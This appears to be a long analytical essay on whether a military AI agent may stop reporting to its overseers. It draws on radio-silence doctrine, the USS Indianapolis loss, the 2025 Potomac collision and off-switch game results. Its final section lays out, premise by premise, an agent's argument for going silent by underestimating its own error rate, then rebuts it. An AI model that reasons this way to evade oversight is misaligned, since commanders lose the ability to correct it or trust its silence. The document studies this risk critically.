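The US services have since disabled advertising IDs on many of their devices. The Air Force finished doing so on its Windows and Android devices on 27 July 2026. But Wyden and Harrigan cite reports that location data from military sites was still on sale. They suggest that some parts of the department may not have finished disabling the IDs, that brokers may be able to recognise phones by other details, or that the data may come from personal phones. A privacy specialist quoted in Satter (2026), *US military turns off ad trackers on devices amid Middle East targeting*, calls the change "definitely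 a positive thing" but warns that apps can track people by combining a phone's technical details with network data. Removing the ID makes the records harder to link, but a phone that spends every night in the same barracks may still be recognisable.

### What this means for an agent's logs

The runners gave their data to Strava, which pooled and published it. Phone users' data went to brokers, who sold it to anyone who paid. Neither exposure came from reports that soldiers sent to headquarters. The hypothetical boat's reports go to one control room over an encrypted link, so Strava is the wrong precedent for an agent to cite as a reason to stop sending them. An enemy might still detect the radio signal, but that risk does not come from pooled data.

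The case for limiting who may hold and combine an agent's logs is much better. Suppose a navy operates thirty such boats for a year, each reporting its position every ten minutes, for a total of almost 1.6 million positions. One boat's track reveals an interest in one harbour, but all the tracks together reveal where the boats launch, which coastal radars they avoid and which harbours the navy cares about most. An adversary who stole the archive could use it to predict next year's missions.

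Citizen Lab's *Fit Leaking* (2018) sorts what fitness data revealed into four types, and each has a likely counterpart in an archive of a military AI agent's logs. This is an inference from the fitness data, since nobody has publicly reported the theft of such logs.

| Type | What fitness data can reveal | What stolen agent logs could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | An outpost, from regular exercise in an empty area | Launch sites, and the places the agents watch |
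| Activity | How busy an embassy or base is | A build-up before an operation, from a rise in missions |
| Profile | Patrol routes, from people who wear trackers on duty | How the agents search, and what makes them withdraw |
| Identification | Who someone is, from the house where a run begins | Which unit was behind a boat or a network intrusion |

Records of an agent's reasoning could do more harm than records of its position. An enemy who learns from them that the boat leaves whenever it sees two patrol craft together can send two to drive it away.

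Lewis thought the data behind Strava's heatmap, with its names and dates, was more dangerous than the map itself, and told Reuters that the map "just said, 'Hack me.'" Quarles said there was no evidence that anyone had tried. Citizen Lab expects any company that collects this much data to attract governments and criminals, and notes that a government may force a company to hand it over. An AI developer that receives logs from every copy of its model would be in the same position. The military may not know what location data companies receive. When lawmakers asked Central Command whether government vehicles in the region were sending location data to their manufacturers, it referred them to the individual services, which manage the contracts.

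A force could keep each mission's logs in a separate store with its own encryption key, delete exact positions once auditors have finished with them, and send the developer fault reports without coordinates. But separating the logs makes oversight harder, because an auditor checking whether every copy of a model makes the same mistake has to compare many missions. That requires pooling some of the data, which would also help a thief. As a compromise, auditors could make the comparison on the force's own systems and give the developer only the results.

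These measures all apply after the reports arrive, so none of them requires the agent to send less. Radio silence would also not protect the archive if the agent handed over its full log at the end of the mission, because the archive would then hold the same information.

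## How commanders order and limit radio silence

Better storage does not stop an enemy from finding a boat by its radio. Armed forces have long had to decide when a unit that could be found this way should stop transmitting, and they have written procedures for it.

The official US definition of EMCON comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), a manual on electromagnetic warfare techniques, repeats it. EMCON's purpose is "to optimize command and control capabilities while minimizing, for operations security" detection by enemy sensors, interference between friendly systems, and enemy interference with a deception plan. Command and control, which means directing forces, comes first in the definition, so a commander who switched off every radio and lost control of the force would have achieved only the second half of that purpose.

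A deception plan can require a unit to transmit more. In *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, McGovern (2025) suggests that commanders make a feint convincing by keeping some units quiet while others transmit more freely. A unit in the feint might not know about the plan and could ruin it by going silent to protect itself.

Paragraph 3-65 of the U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), requires leaders to balance "the risks to the force with the risks to the mission". As the risk to the force grows, they tighten emission control. If they judge the danger of detection too high, their forces switch to communication methods with no electromagnetic signature, such as messengers. Even then, the Army expects units to keep communicating. The paragraph lists fourteen measures, none of which is to stop reporting. Most of them make transmissions shorter, weaker or harder to trace.

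The risk that radio silence poses to the mission is easy to underrate. If a boat watches a harbour but sends no reports, the navy can't use what it has seen until it comes home, however well it has hidden.

The Army released a new edition of the manual in March 2025, according to *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* (Maxwell, 2025), so the wording of the 2022 paragraph may have changed.

### Who decides, and what the order covers

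A US joint commander, who leads forces from several services, first gives each part of the force guidance on using the electromagnetic spectrum. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff procedure, each part then asks a planning cell for authorisation to emit. The cell combines the requests into one plan, the commander approves it, and the cell issues operating instructions as an order. Conditions change quickly, so the approved plan leaves units some discretion over their radios as they carry it out.

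In a U.S. Army unit, the electronic warfare and signal officers assess the risk, and the commander decides how much of it to accept. The commander can set one of five EMCON levels. The Army tells commanders to treat the middle one, level 3 or "amber", as the baseline during operations, so a unit in the field is normally under partial restriction. A matrix lists every emitter the unit owns and the rules for using it at each level. A matrix for the hypothetical boat might allow one satellite transmission every six hours at one level and none at the next, with the navigation radar off and the receiver on at both.

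Ships have a similar document, the EMCON bill. According to *Emission Control*, a chapter of US Navy training material for radio operators, the bill sets up a control centre in charge of all the ship's emissions and makes one person responsible for each emitter. The electronic warfare coordinator normally imposes EMCON, as directed by the task group, the squadron or local instructions. The crew then check off each emitter and monitor the ship's own emissions.

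A 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, an independent forum on naval affairs, compares EMCON to a dimmer instead of an on/off switch. It describes several settings for a group of warships:

| Setting | What may transmit | How the force still communicates |
|---|---|---|
| Everything off | Nothing, including radars, radios and aircraft beacons | One-way messages from shore; visual signals between ships |
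| Commercial emitters only | Navigation radars of a type that thousands of civilian ships carry, and bridge-to-bridge radio | Bridge-to-bridge radio, and perhaps satellite links that are commercial or hard to intercept |
| Selected ships only | A few ships at a time | The transmitting ships share their radar picture with the rest by datalink |
| Everything on | All emitters, once battle has fully begun | Normally, though planners must still stop frequencies from clashing |

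The second setting hides a warship among other vessels, which may work better than silence near a busy port. The third requires some ship to risk transmitting, and the article proposes using uncrewed ships for this so that crewed ones can stay quiet. A navy might therefore want an AI agent's boat to be the only one in the group that keeps transmitting, but an agent that knew only about the danger to its own boat would wrongly go silent.

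Commanders also need to know whether their units are obeying. The U.S. Army has electronic warfare teams periodically survey their own unit's emissions to see what an enemy would learn from them. The National Security Agency monitors military communications and reports weaknesses to the units. At the Army's National Training Center, sensors can produce a heatmap of a visiting unit's signals.

Practice falls short of this. McGovern, an Army captain who has commanded a cavalry troop, writes that many armoured and cavalry units have not yet written EMCON procedures, and that the unclassified manuals contain no examples for them to copy. Major Jenkins, in his article for The Cove, says that no single person in his Australian brigade is responsible for managing its signature, and he wants a planner in the operations cell to do it.

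### Telling others, and ending the silence

People who don't know about a radio silence can mistake it for an accident, so they have to be told. According to *Emission Control*, ships must tell their command about anything that will restrict their communications and should, if at all possible, notify the shore station before a scheduled period of EMCON.

The examples for that second rule are mostly about safety: radio energy that might set off ammunition, a sailor working up a mast near the antennas, and aircraft operations. The rule does not clearly cover a ship that goes quiet because an enemy is near. For details, the chapter refers readers to two official publications, *Fleet Communications* (NTP 4) and *Electronic Warfare Coordination* (NWP 3-51.1). Neither seems to have a current public edition, so what the Navy requires today is uncertain.

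The same chapter covers a ship that goes silent without warning. The shore station keeps listening on the ship's frequencies until the ship transmits again, and also monitors a shared high-command network in case the ship calls there. The ship may try to send its outgoing messages by relay. The Navy thus accepts that silence will sometimes begin before anyone can announce it, and gives the shore station instructions for when that happens.

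Naval units also send notices about where they can receive messages. When a command moves from a two-way circuit to a one-way broadcast, it must send a "communications guard shift" message, according to *Operations Billet Specialty*, a naval training text. A ship about to go quiet can send this message so that its orders go to a channel it will be listening to.

Silence can end at a set time, on a commander's order or because of an event. McGovern describes soldiers who transmit only in designated windows or to report specific information, so the plan has to specify in advance what is important enough to report. Once a battle starts, ships have less reason to stay silent because the enemy knows where they are, and more reason to transmit because they need to coordinate. The U-boat command's August 1943 order to boats that had already been sighted followed similar reasoning.

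When a ship with several channels starts transmitting again, its operators first restore the orderwire, the line they use to talk to each other about the link, and then the channels that carry ordinary messages.

### Commanding units that do not answer

Commanders have to prepare for radio silence before they order it. In *FM 3-0*, the U.S. Army tells leaders to expect periods of disrupted communication and to rely on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. Command posts keep paper maps in case digital displays fail. Units also rehearse a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. A unit might start with a satellite terminal, then fall back on high-frequency radio, a landline and finally a messenger. The Navy has relay systems that use no electronics, with names like PIGEON POST and BEAN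 BAG.

A later chapter of the Army's *FM 3-0* uses the Battle of Midway as an example of initiative without orders. On 4 June 1942, American naval aviators acted without communications from higher headquarters and dealt the Japanese fleet a major blow. The pilots already knew what they were supposed to attack. They used their initiative to carry out that mission and did not need to decide how far their commanders should be able to control them.

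McGovern's best example of command under silence is an exercise in Germany in 1988. The 1st Cavalry Division moved two combat brigades and their support under radio listening silence, the Army's term for listen-only operation. In 42 hours it moved 4,534 vehicles, 813 of them tracked, more than 150 km along three routes. The division had rehearsed the move. Military police and staff teams waited at the refuelling and maintenance stops, where they controlled traffic and sent only necessary reports.

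This worked partly because a road march involves few surprises and nobody was shooting at the columns. The division also replaced most of its radio reports with people at the roadside who could see the vehicles pass, so its commanders could still supervise the march.

A unit can cut many of its messages without much loss. The U.S. Army says most radio communication in its training exercises explains things rather than directing action. Its manual recommends writing a message out before sending it, using short codes for common phrases, and transmitting in rapid bursts.

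### How submarines get their orders

Submarines depend on silence more than most forces, and they have to receive orders while they hide. They can do so partly because seawater weakens very-low-frequency (VLF) radio signals far less than higher-frequency ones. A VLF signal at 20 kHz loses about 5 dB for each metre of depth, while a signal at 300 MHz, the frequency of the hypothetical boat's radio, loses about 5 dB for each *centimetre*. Ten metres down, the VLF signal has lost about 50 dB, which a powerful transmitter ashore can make up for. The 300 MHz signal would have lost about 5,000 dB, which no transmitter could overcome.

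VLF signals also travel very long distances, but a 20 kHz wave is 15 km long, and sending one efficiently takes an enormous antenna. A submarine can therefore receive VLF but cannot reply on it. To reply, it must bring an antenna to the surface and transmit on another frequency, which exposes it to direction finders like those that caught the U-boats.

The people ashore then cannot tell whether an order has arrived, because a hidden vessel cannot safely acknowledge it. The US Navy's fleet broadcast dealt with this by repeating each message on a rerun channel two hours after its first transmission, according to *Operations Billet Specialty*. Traffic from 14:00 to 15:00, for example, went out again between 16:00 and 17:00. Every hour the station also sent a list of its recent messages with their numbers, originators and addressees. The operator aboard checked this list against a log and could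 collect any missing messages from the rerun. This let the crew discover missed orders without asking anyone, but the people ashore still would not know whether the ship had received them.

Submarines also use prearranged communication windows, which the Naval Institute's article recommends for surface ships. Suppose a submarine checks the broadcast every 12 hours and reports once every 24. A recall order sent at a random moment would wait six hours on average, and 12 at most. Just before the next report, the last position headquarters had received would be nearly a day old, and a submarine traveling at 10 knots could be anywhere within about 440 km of it. Its patrol orders would narrow that area by stating where it may go and when it must leave.

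These numbers are only an illustration of the choices a commander makes when setting the windows. Shorter gaps between listening periods let a recall arrive sooner and add little risk if the receiver gives off no signal. More frequent reports keep headquarters better informed, but each one gives the enemy another chance to detect the sender, so a submarine can listen far more often than it transmits.

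### How much silence to practise

Some officers want radio silence to become a habit. The U.S. Naval Institute's article proposes strict EMCON as the default for ships, with set times for outgoing messages. It compares EMCON drill to the gunnery practice of earlier navies, and argues that video calls and email have left staffs and crews poorly prepared to work without them. A crew that seldom practises is also more likely to make mistakes, and flipping one wrong switch can reveal the ship. Bartlett makes a similar case for the Army. He wants officers to treat exposure as a constraint in every plan, to ask how long a unit can transmit before it must move, and to rely on mission command "rather than continuous oversight".

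That last phrase comes close to the argument for letting an AI agent report less, but Bartlett wants commanders to plan the reduction. The Naval Institute's article also says mission command requires trust up and down the chain of command. Officers usually build that trust by training with their subordinates and watching how they behave.

McGovern is more worried about lost coordination. He supports emission control and wants units to train for it, but warns that strict levels make it harder for leaders to control movement, pass on guidance or coordinate changes. Leaders would have to restrict systems such as the Joint Battle Command-Platform, which shows vehicle crews where friendly units are and so makes them less likely to fire on one another. He thinks strict levels suit defence, area security and logistics, where units stay put and make fewer urgent decisions. In a combined attack by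 tanks, infantry and artillery, he expects the need for reliable communication to outweigh the danger from enemy electronic warfare.

The Naval Institute's article acknowledges much of this, including that ships lose awareness when they turn off their radars and that aircraft are less safe without navigation beacons. It also notes that EMCON is fairly simple for a ship on its own, because only that ship bears the consequences, but becomes complex when ships sail together. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about where to start. The article would have ships start from silence and allow set periods of transmission, while McGovern would choose the level of EMCON to suit the operation.

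McGovern's argument is stronger for armies, because the right level of restriction depends so much on what a unit is doing. But he and the Naval Institute agree that crews need practice before they can work safely under restrictions, and neither proposes letting each crew choose its own level as it goes along.

### What makes a silence authorised

Four features distinguish an authorised silence from one that a unit simply adopts, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

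- Someone above the unit orders it, or approves the plan that allows it. This holds across the joint, Army and Navy procedures, and the freedom they leave to units lies within that plan.
- It has limits. The restrictions on emitters are very specific, down to a rule for each radio. Limits on time vary more, because some silences follow a schedule of windows while others last until a commander changes the level or a particular event occurs.
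- Other people know about it. Notice beforehand is the aim, but a ship may have to go quiet at once, and the shore station then keeps a listening watch.
- Orders can still get in. Submarines and the 1988 division both kept receiving while they were silent.

The Joint Battle Command-Platform transmits and receives continuously while it is on, so a crew can silence it only by turning it off, which also stops it from receiving. McGovern recommends turning it on only during reporting windows. A commander who wants to be able to recall the crew between windows must make sure the crew has another receiver.

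## What it has cost to stop tracking friendly forces

A commander who orders radio silence still needs somebody to keep track of the silent unit, because a unit in trouble can look the same as one that is obeying orders. In July 1945 the US Navy lost a heavy cruiser, USS *Indianapolis*, and for three and a half days nobody ashore realised it was missing. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, and investigators found no record of the helicopter broadcasting its position in the previous two years. Official inquiries examined both cases. The missing reports probably led to many deaths in 1945 but made little difference in 2025.

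### USS *Indianapolis*

The *Indianapolis* left Guam on 28 July 1945 for Leyte, in the Philippines, where it was due at 11:00 on 31 July. Just after midnight on 30 July, two explosions sank it within about 20 minutes. The U.S. Navy's *Court of Inquiry, Guam, 13 August 1945* (1945) gives two submarine torpedoes as the most likely cause. Radio operators tried to send a distress signal with the ship's position, but the court believed that damaged equipment had kept the signal from leaving the ship. The Navy found no station that had received it.

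After that, the best sign of trouble was the ship's failure to reach Leyte. Staff there did not act on it, largely because of a security rule. In January 1945 Pacific Fleet headquarters had ordered, in confidential letter 10CL-45, that "Arrival reports shall not be made for combatant ships." The Seventh Fleet had the same rule. The court found that headquarters wanted to cut heavy message traffic for security, and a later history by the U.S. Navy adds that communications in the ports were overloaded. The radio centre at Guam was handling about 18,000 messages a day, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy's historical office. About 700 fighting ships and 400 merchant ships were at sea in the western Pacific. The rule was sensible, because an enemy who intercepted enough arrival reports might have worked out where the fleet was gathering.

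The letter did not forbid reporting that a ship had failed to arrive, but the court found "a definite belief" among the staff responsible at Leyte that the ban on reporting arrivals also covered non-arrivals. This wider ban did almost nothing for security. Arrival reports required a message for every voyage, but warships rarely went missing, so reports of missing ships would have given an enemy very little extra traffic to intercept.

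The letter also gave staff reason to take silence as good news. If the military situation permitted, a ship's commander had to report a change of more than three hours in the arrival time or a detour of more than 40 miles. A ship that sent nothing was therefore supposed to be on course and on time. This works for a late ship that is still afloat, but not for one that has sunk and cannot report.

Staff at the regional headquarters, the Philippine Sea Frontier, marked the cruiser's predicted positions on a plotting board, as usual. Once the arrival time had passed, the board showed the ship safely in Leyte Gulf, and it still did when news of survivors came in. In terms of the safety model described earlier, the controllers kept updating their picture of the ship without any feedback from it.

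Several other people had a chance to notice:

| Who | What they knew | Why they raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant Stewart Gibson, operations officer for the port director at Tacloban, on Leyte | The ship had not arrived | He believed he did not have to act when a warship failed to arrive |
| The port director | When the ship was due | He did not know that it had failed to arrive |
| Rear Admiral Lynde McCormick, whose task group was to train the crew | When the ship was due | His staff failed to decode the dispatch about the training, and he was at sea from 31 July to 2 August, expecting to find the ship in port when he returned |
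| Radio staff planning teletype tests with the ship | They could not make contact | The equipment was new and hard to operate, so the failure did not worry them, and they did not try normal channels |
| Patrol aircrews | They flew near the survivors on 30 and 31 July and 1 August | They were flying too high to have much chance of seeing people in the water |

The radio staff had direct evidence that something was wrong, but they mistakenly blamed their unreliable equipment. An AI agent's overseers could make the same mistake whenever a satellite link dropped.

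Lieutenant Wilbur Gwinn found the survivors by accident. At about 11:00 on 2 August, during a routine patrol, he went to the back of his aircraft to try to repair an antenna. He noticed an oil slick below, followed it down and, at about 11:25, found about 30 men who had been in the water for some 83 hours. The court counted 1,196 people aboard, of whom 876 were missing and four died on the way to hospital, leaving 316 survivors. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes many of the casualties to dehydration and exposure, so an earlier search would probably have saved lives, though nobody can say how many.

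At Guam, the port director normally reported any warship that was 12 hours overdue. The same practice at Leyte would have raised the alarm at 23:00 on 31 July, about 36 hours before Gwinn saw the oil. On 3 August, the day after Gwinn found the survivors, the commander of the Philippine Sea Frontier ordered reports of any warship five hours overdue. That rule would have raised the alarm about 43 hours before Gwinn saw the oil. Even then, the men would already have spent 40 hours in the water, because nobody expected to hear from the ship before it reached port.

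The court blamed the reporting rule for only part of the disaster. It named the lack of a distress message as the primary cause of the delay. The contributory cause was that no one at Leyte asked about the ship, which the court traced mainly to the two fleets' letters. It also blamed Captain Charles McVay for not steering a zigzag course, though it conceded that a submarine with radar could have tracked a zigzagging ship fairly easily.

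The court admitted that no order clearly required the port director to report a missing warship, but held that the duty was implicit in his job. It recommended a letter of admonition for Gibson, a court-martial for McVay, and the addition of instructions on non-arrivals to letter 10CL-45. Nimitz, the admiral commanding the Pacific Fleet, approved that addition in principle and promised specific instructions in a forthcoming revision.

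### The helicopter near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, published its final report a year later.

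The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out, a signal that gives an aircraft's satellite-navigation position, altitude and speed at least once a second. Other aircraft need separate equipment, known as ADS-B In, to receive it. Since 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required ADS-B Out in most controlled US airspace, but it has never required ADS-B In.

The broadcast is largely unencrypted and anybody can see it on flight-tracking apps, so the military has a real reason to switch it off on some flights. FAA rules let a crew do so on a "sensitive government mission" with the FAA's authorisation. A 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon exempted certain military aircraft, and Congress wrote the exemption into the defence act for fiscal 2019, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

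The helicopter's brigade interpreted "sensitive" very broadly. Its written procedures told crews on sensitive or classified missions to use older transponder modes instead of ADS-B Out. (A transponder is a radio that answers radar signals, in most modes with the aircraft's identity and altitude.) According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the brigade counted flights to familiarise pilots with the area, training flights to mission sites and flights that used mission routes as sensitive. The Black Hawk was on a pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles, which counted as training to mission sites, so the crew did not have to use ADS-B Out.

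Investigators found the transponder set to ON, but incorrect settings dating from its installation had stopped it from broadcasting, so the exemption does not explain the missing broadcast. The FAA had no ADS-B data from the helicopter for the previous 730 days. Since at least October 2023, the transponder had also been switching intermittently between the helicopter's own address and a wrong one.

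Other accounts are less exact. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) attributes the missing broadcast to security concerns, and *Congressional report critical of military actions in January crash near Reagan National* (WTOP News, 2025) reports that the device was turned off. The Army's investigation also found a technical fault and blamed it on improper maintenance, according to *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* (Military Times, 2026). The NTSB's explanation deserves the most weight because its investigators examined the transponder.

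The broadcast fault probably went unnoticed for two years because nobody expected to receive a signal. The flights had permission to stay silent, so an empty record did not suggest a fault or a violation, as it would have on a flight required to broadcast. The brigade could still have found the fault with a routine equipment check.

### How much the missing broadcast mattered

Air traffic controllers could still see the helicopter because its transponder was replying to FAA radar, and the controller spoke to its crew about the airliner twice before the collision. The NTSB concluded that ADS-B Out would not have improved the information the controller received. It would not have helped the airliner's crew either, because their aircraft had no ADS-B In.

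The airliner did have a collision-warning system that could locate the helicopter from its transponder replies. It gave the pilots a traffic alert about 19 seconds before impact, but the plane was too low for the system to issue climb or descend commands. The pilots were busy lining up with the runway, and the helicopter's lights were hard to see against the city. They apparently saw it about one second before the collision.

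The missing broadcast did not keep the flight secret either. Ground stations located the helicopter by comparing the arrival times of its transponder signals, much as militaries locate enemy radios, and public databases showed its track for the last part of the flight. A summary by the House Subcommittee on Military and Foreign Affairs says the lack of ADS-B Out prevented other aircraft and the public from detecting the helicopter, but the NTSB's findings contradict both claims. The summary has better evidence of a wider problem in the testimony of a medical helicopter operator, who said military helicopters were "not usually transmitting ADS-B", which left his pilots searching for them by eye.

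The NTSB blamed the collision mainly on the FAA, which had put a helicopter route very close to a runway approach and failed to act on evidence of the danger. The route could leave as little as 75 feet of vertical separation, according to AVweb's *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision*. Controllers also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter was above the route's maximum altitude, partly because the Army had not made sure its pilots understood altimeter errors. When the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

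ADS-B In might have helped more than ADS-B Out. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets at low level, and their helmets could not play the audible alert. The NTSB therefore recommended requiring ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever aircraft must already use ADS-B Out.

### What the Army and Congress did about the exemption

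The Army inspected all 3,585 of its helicopters and introduced recurring checks. WTOP News reported that by December 2025 the Pentagon was also requiring crews to keep their broadcast systems on during training missions. The checks probably matter more for this fault, because an order to switch on the broadcast would not have helped a helicopter whose setting was already ON.

Army investigators later recommended using ADS-B Out around Washington and the busiest US airports. Their report, which the Army released in October 2026, also recommended ADS-B In receivers for flights over heavily built-up areas. It does not represent the Defense Department's official position.

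Congress has found the exemption harder to settle. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would repeal the 2019 provision and let the FAA grant exemptions only for sensitive government missions. The Pentagon had supported the bill but withdrew its support the day before the House voted, according to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*. The Pentagon cited unresolved costs and "operational security risks affecting national defense activities". The sponsors replied that the bill already made exceptions for certain classified flights. On 24 February 2026 the House voted 264–133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds majority that the fast-track procedure required, according to Roll Call's *Senate aviation safety bill rejected by House* (2026).

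The House then passed its own bill, which gave military aircraft wider exemptions on operational security grounds. On 17 November 2026 senators announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft, but the two chambers had still not agreed on the military provisions.

Their disagreement is largely about who decides which flights are sensitive. The brigade's rules show how broadly an organisation can define "sensitive" when it also wants the exemption. The Senate's approach would work better if the FAA examined the reasons for each type of flight and had enough information to challenge the military's judgement.

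### How silence became routine

At Leyte and in the Army brigade, a security measure spread to cases where it did little good. Staff at Leyte extended the ban on arrival reports by assumption, and a careful reader of the letter could have corrected them. The brigade, however, put its broad definition in writing, so an auditor who checked only whether pilots followed their procedures would have found nothing wrong with a training flight that did not broadcast.

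The NTSB uses "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual drift away from required standards. It applies the term to pilots' and controllers' habits in keeping aircraft apart by sight, not to the ADS-B exemption. The term fits the exemption poorly, since crews could fly without broadcasting and still follow the rules.

A navy could make either mistake with AI agents. Suppose it first lets its harbour-watching boats go silent when patrol craft are near, then on every mission off a hostile coast, including exercises. Long gaps in reporting would become normal. Without an alarm for missed reports and a record of which silences a commander had approved, the control room could no longer tell an authorised silence from a broken radio or an agent's own decision to stop reporting.

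Neither the cruiser's crew nor the helicopter's was trying to avoid supervision, which is an important limit on the comparison with an AI agent. Radio operators on the *Indianapolis* tried to call for help as their ship sank, and the helicopter's crew were talking to the control tower seconds before the collision. These cases show how organisations can overlook silence, but they provide no evidence of how often an AI agent would choose to be silent.

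## The agent's argument for cutting its reports, premise by premise

An AI agent that chose to go silent could defend the choice with a respectable argument. Written out in full for the boat off the hostile harbour, it would look like this:

1. The mission requires the boat to stay undetected.
2. Each report makes it more likely that the enemy will detect the boat.
3. The expected loss from detection is greater than the value of being overseen.
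4. The agent may make this judgement itself.
5. So the agent should stop reporting.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with at least one of the four premises. This is harder than it looks because each premise is true on some missions.

### Secrecy and the danger of transmitting

Some missions fail if they are detected. If the harbour's defenders find the boat, they can sink or capture it, move whatever it was watching and search for others like it. A commander might therefore reasonably value secrecy above any single report.

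But the navy sent the boat to find out what happens in the harbour, and secrecy is a sub-goal that serves this purpose. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) explains how an agent built on a large language model could lose sight of this. Such an agent breaks a commander's instruction into sub-goals and reprioritises them when circumstances change, without waiting for a person's approval. When a patrol appears, the agent might make staying hidden its top priority and begin to treat reports as a threat to the mission, even though the mission's purpose was to obtain them.

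The premise about detection is true whenever the boat transmits by radio within range of an enemy receiver. It justifies a pause in transmission, but an agent could easily use it to justify much more.

If the agent stops sending its log, it might also stop keeping one, but it has no good reason to. A patrol craft can't detect the boat writing to a disk inside its hull. The log could help an enemy who captured the boat, but encryption can protect it as long as the key is not also on board.

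The agent might also switch off its receiver, but listening does not expose the boat if engineers have checked that the receiver leaks no detectable signal. Even if the agent has to leave a data link that requires acknowledgements, it can still listen for a recall order on a one-way broadcast.

An agent working on its own side's wired network, like the Army's network-defence agents, has an even weaker case for cutting its reports, because they give off no radio signal for an enemy to find. An intruder already inside the network might notice the reports, but the overseers would urgently want to know about an intruder, and the agent should look for another way to tell them.

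Finally, the agent might stop reporting for much longer than the danger lasts. Suppose a patrol takes 40 minutes to pass. If the boat reports every ten minutes, it would skip four reports. A ten-day mission has 1,440 reports, and the patrol is no reason to skip the other 1,436.

### Weighing detection against oversight

The premise about expected loss is sometimes true, because a report can do more harm than good. If a patrol is close and the boat is drifting with its engine off, the officers ashore probably have nothing to correct, and sending another report could lead to the loss of the boat.

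A simple rule shows what the agent has to compare. Silence pays only if:

added probability of detection × loss if detected > probability that the agent is about to act wrongly × harm × chance that oversight prevents it

Suppose losing the boat is a harm of 100 units, and a report adds 0.02 to the probability of detection. The left side is 0.02 × 100 = 2. Suppose also that there is a 0.01 probability that the agent is about to do something much worse, such as starting an incident in a neutral state's waters, with a harm of 1,000 units. If the agent reports, the officers would prevent this half the time. The right side is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5, so the agent should report.

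If the agent puts its own probability of error at 0.001, the right side falls to 0.5 and the calculation favours silence, although nothing has changed in the harbour or the control room. With the other values fixed, the decision changes at an error probability of 0.004.

These values are only illustrative, but the same weakness would appear with others. The agent has to judge the probability that it is wrong, and it is less able to judge this than anything else in the rule. It may notice a jammed rudder, but it is much less likely to notice that its map puts the neutral boundary in the wrong place, because it would use the same map to check its course. Similarly, if the agent misunderstands its orders, the misunderstanding leads it both to take the wrong action and to be confident that the action is right.

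Other people can estimate the agent's error rate, but it takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.004, testers would need to see about 750 comparable decisions without an error. Comparable decisions are difficult to produce because conditions on a test range differ from those on a hostile coast.

The agent has a better argument if oversight is unlikely to prevent harm, because the navy then loses little by ending it. Davidovic thinks that real-time human oversight of agents like these is impossible, because they process too much information too quickly, and that any effective monitor would have to be another AI system. If the officers could prevent only one wrong act in ten, the right side of the rule would be 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1, and the rule would favor silence even with an honest estimate of error.

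Her argument mainly concerns agents that combine data from many sensors to help find targets. Officers can see that a boat is in the wrong waters without following all of such an agent's reasoning. The chance of prevention may be high for errors that show up in a position report and close to zero for a subtle error of reasoning. An agent that used one low figure for both would undervalue its position reports.

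The rule also omits some of the value of reporting. The navy wants the intelligence in the reports, and the developer can use them to find faults in other copies of the model. Silence must therefore pass the test to be worthwhile, but passing is not always enough.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a simpler form of this decision, in which one robot chooses between acting alone and letting one human stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

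Suppose the agent on the boat is considering whether to follow a ship out of the harbour. It thinks following it is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting alone yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Deferring to a well-informed human yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.

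Deferring therefore gains 6 over acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it always gains if it thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information about what the human wants.

The gain from deferring disappears when the robot is certain. If it is sure that following the ship is worth +10, bypassing the human and waiting for the human both yield 10, so it has no reason to prefer either.

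In the original game, deferring carries no penalty. On the boat, a request for permission is a transmission that could be detected, so an extended game would subtract a penalty for that risk. With the penalty of 2 from the earlier example, deferring yields 5, compared with 1 for acting alone, and it stays the better choice as long as the penalty is below 6. But an agent that put the probability of harm at 0.001 instead of 0.3 would expect 9.97 from acting alone and 9.99 from deferring, before any penalty. Almost any risk of detection would outweigh that gain of 0.02.

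The decision rule is closely related to this extension. The gain of 6 is 0.3 × 20, the probability that the action is wrong times the harm, with a human who always prevents it. The rule adds the possibility that the human fails. (This holds when the agent would otherwise act. If it would otherwise switch itself off, the gain from deferring is a good action that it would have missed.)

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a similar result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. If communication between the human and the robot carries a penalty, a robot that is certain what the human wants never defers, even if the human is perfectly rational. They count this as disabling the off switch, and they advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages to the robot.

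A navy can follow that advice only in part, because the enemy creates much of the disincentive to report. The navy can at least avoid adding to it. If developers trained an agent with a large penalty for every transmission, they would teach it that oversight is undesirable even where no enemy is listening.

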